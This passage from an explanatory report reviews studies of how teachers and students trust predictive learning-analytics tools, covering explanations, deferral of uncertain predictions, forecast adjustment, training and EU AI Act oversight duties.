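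They asked online workers to imagine preparing for an important entrance exam with an app that used one of these algorithms, and analysed 136 people's answers. Everyone read a one-sentence description of knowledge tracing. A random half also read about the information it uses, and a separately chosen half saw a chart of the estimated probabilities instead of a plain table of right and wrong answers.

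Participants who got both the longer description and the chart rated knowledge tracing as more accurate, compared with the simple rule, and had more confidence that the app would prepare them well. Trust rose similarly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.076). The explanations also made the algorithm seem more sophisticated, but didn't significantly affect how well participants thought they understood it.

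Participants saw no evidence of how accurate either algorithm was, and the paper describes earlier research as mixed on whether knowledge tracing beats simple rules like this one. The explanations seem to have made the algorithm look more accurate without giving people a good reason to think so. The explanations didn't significantly change which algorithm people preferred, perhaps because most already favoured knowledge tracing. Educators later showed a similar preference for complex algorithms over simple ones.

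An explanation can include the algorithm's weaknesses. Yeh, Cowit and Howley (2023), in *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, taught undergraduates about knowledge tracing with an interactive website. One group worked through four activities on the algorithm's limitations, such as not accounting for forgetting. A second group got a short illustrated summary of the same limitations, and a third was told nothing about them. The analysis covered 64 students.

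Students given the short summary trusted the algorithm less than both those given the full activities and those who learned nothing about limitations. But they scored 92% on questions about limitations, close to the activities group's 94% and above the third group's 88%. Knowledge of the limitations therefore can't explain why the summary group trusted the algorithm less than the activities group did. Students also rated the design of the summary version lowest, so they may have trusted the algorithm less because they liked the explanation less.

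A college that adds a short warning to its dashboard could therefore lower teachers' trust, as the ranges did in the experiments with English teachers. Lower trust isn't always bad, but the students weren't deciding whether to follow particular predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the summary would have helped them reject wrong ones.

### When the result is a surprise

People may pay more attention to an explanation when they didn't expect the result. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied this with 103 learners on an online course who had graded their own essays and then received a grade based on their classmates' marks. Learners saw one of three randomly chosen messages with the grade:

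- low transparency: the grade came from their peers
- medium transparency: an algorithm had also adjusted the grade for harsh, generous or inaccurate markers
- high transparency: the same explanation, along with each peer's mark and how the algorithm had adjusted it

Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counts as disappointing if it was more than two points below the learner's own.

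| Transparency | Grade about as expected | Disappointing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Medium | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| High | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less in the low- and high-transparency conditions, but not in the medium one. For learners whose grades were about as expected, transparency made no clear difference. The averages are uncertain because the groups were small, with 30 to 39 learners per message even before they were split by disappointment.

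The idea for the experiment came from a real class in which some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. Students were reassured when the instructor promised to adjust the grades, then upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades side by side. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or reminded them of the disappointing result. Learners in the high condition did report understanding the grading less well than those in the medium condition.

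The medium message described a procedure, but it also gave learners a reason to accept the grade by stating that the algorithm corrected for unfair marking. A neutral description of the same length might have reassured them less.

Teachers get surprising results too. Suppose the physics teacher is surprised that the tool flagged both the boy with the book and the girl who has stopped handing in work. A general explanation of how carefully the tool combines its data might make her more willing to accept both flags, although only the girl needs help. To tell which student needs help, she needs to know that the tool flagged the girl for missing homework and the boy for missing logins.

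If teachers react to details as the disappointed learners did, a college that chose the explanation with the highest trust ratings would leave out the most useful details. But the learners were reacting to their own grades and had reason to feel wronged. A teacher reading about someone else might be more patient with the figures.

### What researchers have measured

The review *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards* (2026) covers 22 studies from 2015 to 2025 on how dashboards explain predictions and how those explanations affect educators' trust and teaching decisions. It analyses each study on four dimensions: how transparent the algorithm is, whether the explanation makes sense for teaching, whether it serves a goal, and how much control the user has. The review finds a gap between explanations that are technically sound and ones that educators can use. The boy's SHAP figures,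 for example, are exact but don't show the teacher what to do in Thursday's revision session.

None of the four dimensions measures whether teachers can tell right predictions from wrong ones, so a dashboard could do well on all four and still lead them to follow its wrong predictions.

Explanations can help teachers catch errors in predictions, but there are other reasons to provide them. In a 2023 commentary, Kizilcec treats explanation as an ethical choice, because people should be able to understand how a tool works and who is responsible for it. An adviser may also need something specific to discuss with a flagged student. But Kizilcec says it is unclear whether educators resist these tools because they lack explanations or because of a more basic aversion to algorithms. Kizilcec also warns that designers shouldn't try to maximise trust, since this could lead to over-reliance.

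Kizilcec is leading a project on such questions with 3,600 American educators, which the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2023 to 2028. ECR Hub's *Improving educators' trust in and effective uses of predictive learning analytics* describes three planned online randomised trials, each repeated to check the results, in which educators will see a simulated student-success tool. The researchers will vary how much they reveal about the algorithm and whether they present its procedure as fair. They are particularly interested in cases where predictions are very uncertain or contradict what the educator expected.

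These online trials will measure perceptions, attitudes and what educators say they intend to do, but not what they actually do. A later field experiment at a university should provide evidence about behaviour, because it will test whether improvements to the university's existing system for identifying at-risk students encourage teaching staff to contact those students.

According to ECR Hub, three publications are related to the project. However, no title on the publication list that Kizilcec (2026) updated in February mentions either a trial of a student-success tool with educators or the project's "noise audit", which will measure how differently educators respond to the same information about students.

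Suppose 100 tutors see Leah's record, and half would phone her and half would do nothing. Whether she gets help then depends on which tutor she has, and two tutors chosen at random would disagree about half the time. If a college found this much variation in an audit, it might gain more from agreeing on when to contact students than from improving its explanations.

But tutors can also agree more because more of them make the same mistake. In the praise experiment, about 52% of tutors' judgements without advice were wrong on the messages the AI misjudged. If that rate were the same for every such message, two random tutors would disagree about 50% of the time. With the AI's verdict and written reasons, 75% of these judgements were wrong, and the same calculation gives a disagreement rate of about 38%. The tutors would look more consistent in a noise audit, even though more of their judgements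 were wrong. To detect this, the audit would need to include past students whose results the researchers already know.

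## Design choices that bring reliance into line with accuracy

Besides changing how predictions are displayed, a college that wants its tutors to make better decisions can choose which predictions they see, whether they see them before or after forming their own view, and how much they can alter them. Each of these choices takes time that tutors could otherwise spend with students.

### Leaving uncertain students to the teacher

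When model confidence is low, a tool can withhold its prediction and ask the teacher to judge instead, which researchers call deferral. Galici suggests showing an empty result for such students, so that teachers realise the model may not have had enough data. The student still has to appear on the list, because a teacher who sees no flag will probably assume the model predicted a pass.

Deferral raises accuracy only if the teacher does better than the model on the deferred students. Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 students. Its confidence is high for 80 of them, and 72 of those predictions are right. The other 20 have scores near the cut-off, and the model is right about 11 of them, for a total of 83 right predictions. The table shows what happens if a teacher judges those 20 instead.

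| Teacher's accuracy on the 20 students | Right predictions out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82 | −1 |
| 55% | 83 | 0 |
| 70% | 86 | +3 |
| 100% | 92 | +9 |

A teacher who would be right about only 75 of the 100 students, fewer than the model, would still help by getting 14 of these 20 right, three more than the model. If each judgement takes ten minutes, the 20 students would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the earlier example, contacting a student took an hour, or 1 unit, and contacting one who would otherwise fail brought a net gain of 3 units. Finding three such students would gain 9 units for about 3.3 units of her time. Avoiding three needless contacts would save only 3 units, slightly less than the time she spent.

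Deferral can't catch unknown unknowns, because the teacher takes over only the cases where the model reports low confidence. In the example, eight errors remain among the 80 confident predictions, however good the teacher is. Student A, who failed the maths course after the model confidently predicted a pass, would be one of them. The teacher could also check some of the confident predictions, but a random sample of ten would include only one of the eight errors on average.

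Looking at such students may not be enough either. Galici also asked the 60 lecturers who judged students from charts what they would do about each one. Contacting the student came up 25 times in their comments when the network had confidently and correctly predicted failure. When a student failed after a confident prediction of a pass, it came up only 13 times, about as often as for students who were never in danger (14).

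### Do teachers forecast better than models?

The same lecturers' predictions provide some evidence on whether deferral would work. When the network wrongly predicted a pass with low confidence, 60% of the lecturers' predictions were right, compared with 40% when it made the same mistake with high confidence. Lecturers therefore seem better at correcting the errors that deferral would pass to them. But results varied a lot between students. For one student who passed after the network predicted failure with low confidence, fewer than 8% of lecturers were right.

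However, the study included uncertain predictions only when they were wrong, and a tool has to withhold predictions before anyone knows whether they are right. Suppose the network is right about 60 of every 100 students with scores near the cut-off. If lecturers correct 60% of the 40 errors, they get 24 of those students right. They would then have to be right about 36 of the other 60 to match the network, but nobody measured how accurate they would be on those students.

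*Strategic use of predictive analytics for student retention in blended higher education* (Ayhan, 2026) compared model and instructor forecasts for 523 ordinary students at three Turkish universities. The best of four models was right 70.0% of the time, and instructors, who made their predictions after four weeks, were right 69.4% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 70.6% of the time, because 369 of the students passed. The model was still more useful than predicting a pass for everyone, because it identified 68% of the students in the test data who failed.

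Instructors scored slightly higher than the model on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity (0.70 versus 0.67). Ayhan also reports that the two made different kinds of errors, which is promising for deferral. These results need some caution because the paper lists a separate "match rate" with students' real results (0.61 for instructors and 0.62 for the model), although this should be the same as accuracy. The model's data also covered a semester, so it may have had more information than instructors had after four weeks.

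Neither study shows whether teachers are more accurate than the tool for students whose predictions it would withhold. A college could find out by asking teachers to record a forecast for every student before they see the tool's predictions, then comparing both with the end-of-term results. At one minute per student, a lecturer with 300 students would need five hours, so a one-off test with a sample would be sensible.

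### Confident predictions and effort

A tool could also hide its most confident predictions, the opposite of deferral, so that people keep thinking for themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) examined this in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true or false. They estimated V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI's probability x that it is true.

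If the AI's probabilities are calibrated and it gives a statement probability x of being true, someone who follows the AI will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). For example, if the AI gives each of 100 statements a probability of 0.95, following it would give 95 right answers on average. If people who see this figure get only 90 right, their own judgement has led to five fewer right answers than following the AI would give on average.

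When people saw confident predictions, they did worse than if they had simply followed the AI. They also put in less effort, but this had little effect on the quality of their own judgement. The bigger problem was that they gave their own judgement too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues found no reason to hide confident predictions, because the information helped people more than the loss of effort hurt them.

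A second experiment tested five policies. When the AI could decide some cases alone, the best policy let it decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Withholding the prediction in the uncertain cases made no significant difference. When people had to decide every case, showing them the AI's probabilities was clearly better than showing nothing, and showing only three levels of probability worked about as well as showing exact figures.

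This suggests that a college would lose little by withholding scores close to the cut-off, as long as it told the teacher which students to look at. It gives less support for letting a student-success tool act alone when its confidence is high. If the tool acted alone on a predicted pass, no teacher would consider the student, so nobody would have a chance to notice Student A. The policy also depends on calibrated probabilities, which a model from another university may not provide.

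The fact-checkers probably also had less information of their own than a teacher who has known a pupil for months. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, people would add almost nothing to full automation in the fact-checking task. But the physics teacher could still add to a better model's prediction, because no record shows that the boy practises from a printed book.

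Spending less effort on confident predictions can be sensible, because a tutor who spends less time on students with scores near 0 or 1 has more time to ask about Tom. It is harmful when the confidence is unwarranted, as with Student A.

### Judging before seeing the prediction

Asking teachers to make their own prediction before they see the tool's should reduce anchoring. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues tested this with 59 trainee teachers. Each predicted the final grades of 25 real students from eight facts, including study time, absences and two earlier grades. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's prediction straight away. The others made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

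The table shows the average error in grade points and the average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | AI's prediction shown first | Own prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Error when they agreed with the AI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error when they disagreed | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Confidence when they agreed | 5.93 | 5.68 |
| Confidence when they disagreed | 5.94 | 5.26 |

Wang and colleagues found that judging first had no significant effect on error, but participants who did so were significantly less confident. The error estimate seems to cover mainly cases of agreement, since the analysis has a separate term for disagreement. When there was disagreement, people who had judged first made smaller errors, though the difference fell just short of significance. The paper doesn't separate the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, so it can't show whether judging first reduced over-reliance.

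The paper warns that judging before seeing the AI's prediction can damage confidence, which lowers trust and leads to larger errors. But in its statistical model, more confident people made larger errors when trust was held constant. The trainees who saw the AI's prediction first were as confident when they disagreed with it as when they agreed. Those who judged first became less confident when they disagreed, which could prompt a teacher to look again. The students' earlier grades also made the task fairly easy, so there was little room for either procedure to improve accuracy.

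People who commit to an answer may also hold on to it when they shouldn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them an AI's answers and told them it had been right about 76% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8%. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show how much of this came from answering first.

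The time a tutor needs to make her own forecasts depends on which students she judges. If she judges only the forty flagged students on her list, she already knows what the tool predicts for them. To form an independent view, she has to judge unflagged students too. A school teacher with 30 pupils can manage this, but a lecturer with 300 students knows too little about most of them for it to be worthwhile.

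### Matching the help to the task

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the best kind of help depends on the task. They gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, and gave 80 other people ten questions about what follows from a short argument, taken from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right about six out of ten. In the puzzle experiment, the group without AI help was right 24.6% of the time, while groups with AI help were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding probabilities, a written explanation or a heat map of the image made no significant difference compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

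The logic questions gave a different result.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by an AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they did better than the AI alone. This is consistent with calibrated reliance, although they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The paper gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrections, which suggests a copying mistake, and the accuracy result is the more reliable of the two.

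The difference probably depends on more than whether an explanation uses words or pictures, since written reasons increased over-reliance among tutors judging messages of praise, which is also a language task. A reader can check each step of a logical explanation against the argument on the page. An explanation of a risk score is harder to test because nothing on a teacher's screen shows whether a student will pass next June.

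Parts of a prediction are still easy to check. A teacher can open the gradebook and see within a minute or two whether a student has handed in no homework for three weeks. A tool could therefore give reasons where the teacher can verify them and an uncertainty range where she can't. Cohen and colleagues did not study teachers or forecasts, so a college would have to test this combination itself.

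### Combining two judgements

A tool can also combine the teacher's forecast with its own. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule on the visual puzzles, using answers from people who had seen the AI's probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer if its most likely option was much more probable than the next one, and otherwise kept the person's. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people's answers and 60% for the AI alone.

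The gain came entirely from fewer rejections of right answers, and it outweighed a small loss on the AI's errors. Under the rule, the share of right AI answers accepted rose from 75.8% to 95.0%. The share of wrong ones corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule overruled people who had noticed a confident error. It would also overrule a teacher who knew that Student H had enough maths to pass. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it needs a new test.

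*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a more cautious method. The person lists the outcomes she thinks possible, and the AI revises the list, mainly by adding outcomes she has missed. The AI must rarely remove an outcome that turns out to be correct. When the only outcomes are pass and fail, adding "fail" to a teacher's "pass" amounts to asking her to look at the student again.

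Suppose a teacher expects 100 students to pass, but 12 of them will fail. The tool predicts that 20 of the 100 will fail, including 8 of the 12. If she spends ten minutes reviewing each of the 20, that takes 200 minutes, or 25 minutes for each failing student the tool correctly flagged. Reviewing these students would help with the problem at the Open University, where tutors mostly used predictions to confirm worries they already had. The tool would still miss Student A, but the teacher might have predicted that failure herself.

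Combining a teacher's forecast with the model's works best when the two are wrong about different students. Even then, it may be only slightly more accurate than dividing the cases between them. In the fact-checking experiment, the best possible combination of people's stated probabilities and the AI's was hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and people decide the rest. Teachers may contribute more than the fact-checkers did, but only if they record what they know, which takes longer than reading a score.

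### Forecasts that teachers can adjust

In a 2018 follow-up to their experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more likely to choose an imperfect model if they could slightly adjust its predictions. People who could do so also made more accurate forecasts overall.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who forecast hourly bike rentals. Participants learned that the model was wrong by 80 bikes on average. One group could only use its forecasts unchanged or ignore them, a second could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely. Within each group, some people also saw graphs of how weather and time affected the forecast.

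Participants who could adjust forecasts by up to 50 chose the model significantly more often than those who couldn't adjust them. The graphs had a small, nonsignificant effect, and there was no sign that people needed them to benefit from adjusting forecasts. This fits the idea that control matters more to people than seeing how a model works.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can improve results even if their changes are poor, because more people may then use the model. Suppose the model's average error is 80 and the average error of people forecasting on their own is 150. If half of them use the model unchanged, the overall average error is 115. If the chance to adjust persuades 80% to use it, but their changes raise its error to 90, the overall average is 102. Bohlen and colleagues note that most changes to the model's forecasts made them worse. Still, 67 people with access to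 its forecasts beat the model over 20 rounds, while only one person without access did. Some of the 67 may have been lucky, but others may have spotted real errors in the forecasts.

Participants chose only once, before they started, whether to use the model, so the experiment shows a general increase in reliance. A teacher needs to decide student by student. A limit on adjustments would also hinder her when she knows something important about a student. If the physics teacher could lower the boy's risk score of 0.60 by at most 0.10, he would stay above a cut-off of 0.25, and she would have to book him into a revision session he didn't need. A limit makes more sense for a lecturer who has only a vague impression of a student.

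A teacher can adjust a score in seconds. Adding a short reason, such as "works from a printed book", might take another minute, but it would show the college which information its model lacks. It would also let the college check at the end of term whether teachers' changes had made the scores more accurate.

### Training with past students

Nazaretsky and colleagues designed a professional development programme to improve teachers' trust in AI tools. Better understanding may well make teachers more willing to try a tool. But a programme that raises trust in every prediction could lead them to accept more wrong ones, so the college should also measure how teachers' decisions change.

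The fact-checking results suggest that training should help teachers judge their own accuracy. People underused the AI mainly because they overestimated how accurate they were, and a lecture on how the model works wouldn't correct that. Teachers could instead predict past students' results from anonymous records, see the tool's predictions and then learn the actual results. The trainee teachers in Wang and colleagues' experiment never learned the real grades, so they couldn't find out when to follow the AI.

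A teacher who spent two minutes on each forecast could judge thirty past students in an hour. That is enough to see some typical errors, but not to measure her accuracy precisely. If she got 70% right, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. If twenty teachers each judged thirty different students, their 600 forecasts would reduce the margin for the group to about 4 points.

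The practice cases should include the tool's right and wrong predictions in realistic proportions. Teachers who practised only on its most striking mistakes would learn to recognise some blind spots but also conclude that the tool is usually wrong. Because records leave out what teachers learn from meeting students, the exercise may underestimate the judgement of school teachers more than that of lecturers with large classes.

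### Legal duties in the European Union

Some of these choices will become legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding on admissions and evaluating learning outcomes. Providers of such systems must tell the institutions that use them how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or override that output. Schools and universities must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

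These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in its guide, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Lewis Silkin, a law firm, also notes that not every AI system in education is high-risk. A tool that predicts exam results to guide teaching could count as evaluating learning outcomes, but it is less clear whether one that only predicts dropout would. Article 6 of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, allows exceptions for some listed uses, but not for systems that profile people. Scoring each student's risk from personal records would almost certainly count as profiling.

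The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of which systems count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft, published on 19 May 2026, won't be binding even in its final form. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which systems qualify.

The Act doesn't specifically require a tool to show a range for each student. Information about accuracy goes to the institution, so a college could receive a detailed account of the model's weaknesses and still leave it out of the dashboard. An adviser with forty flagged students and time for ten meetings may also be allowed to override predictions but lack the time to work out which ones to override.
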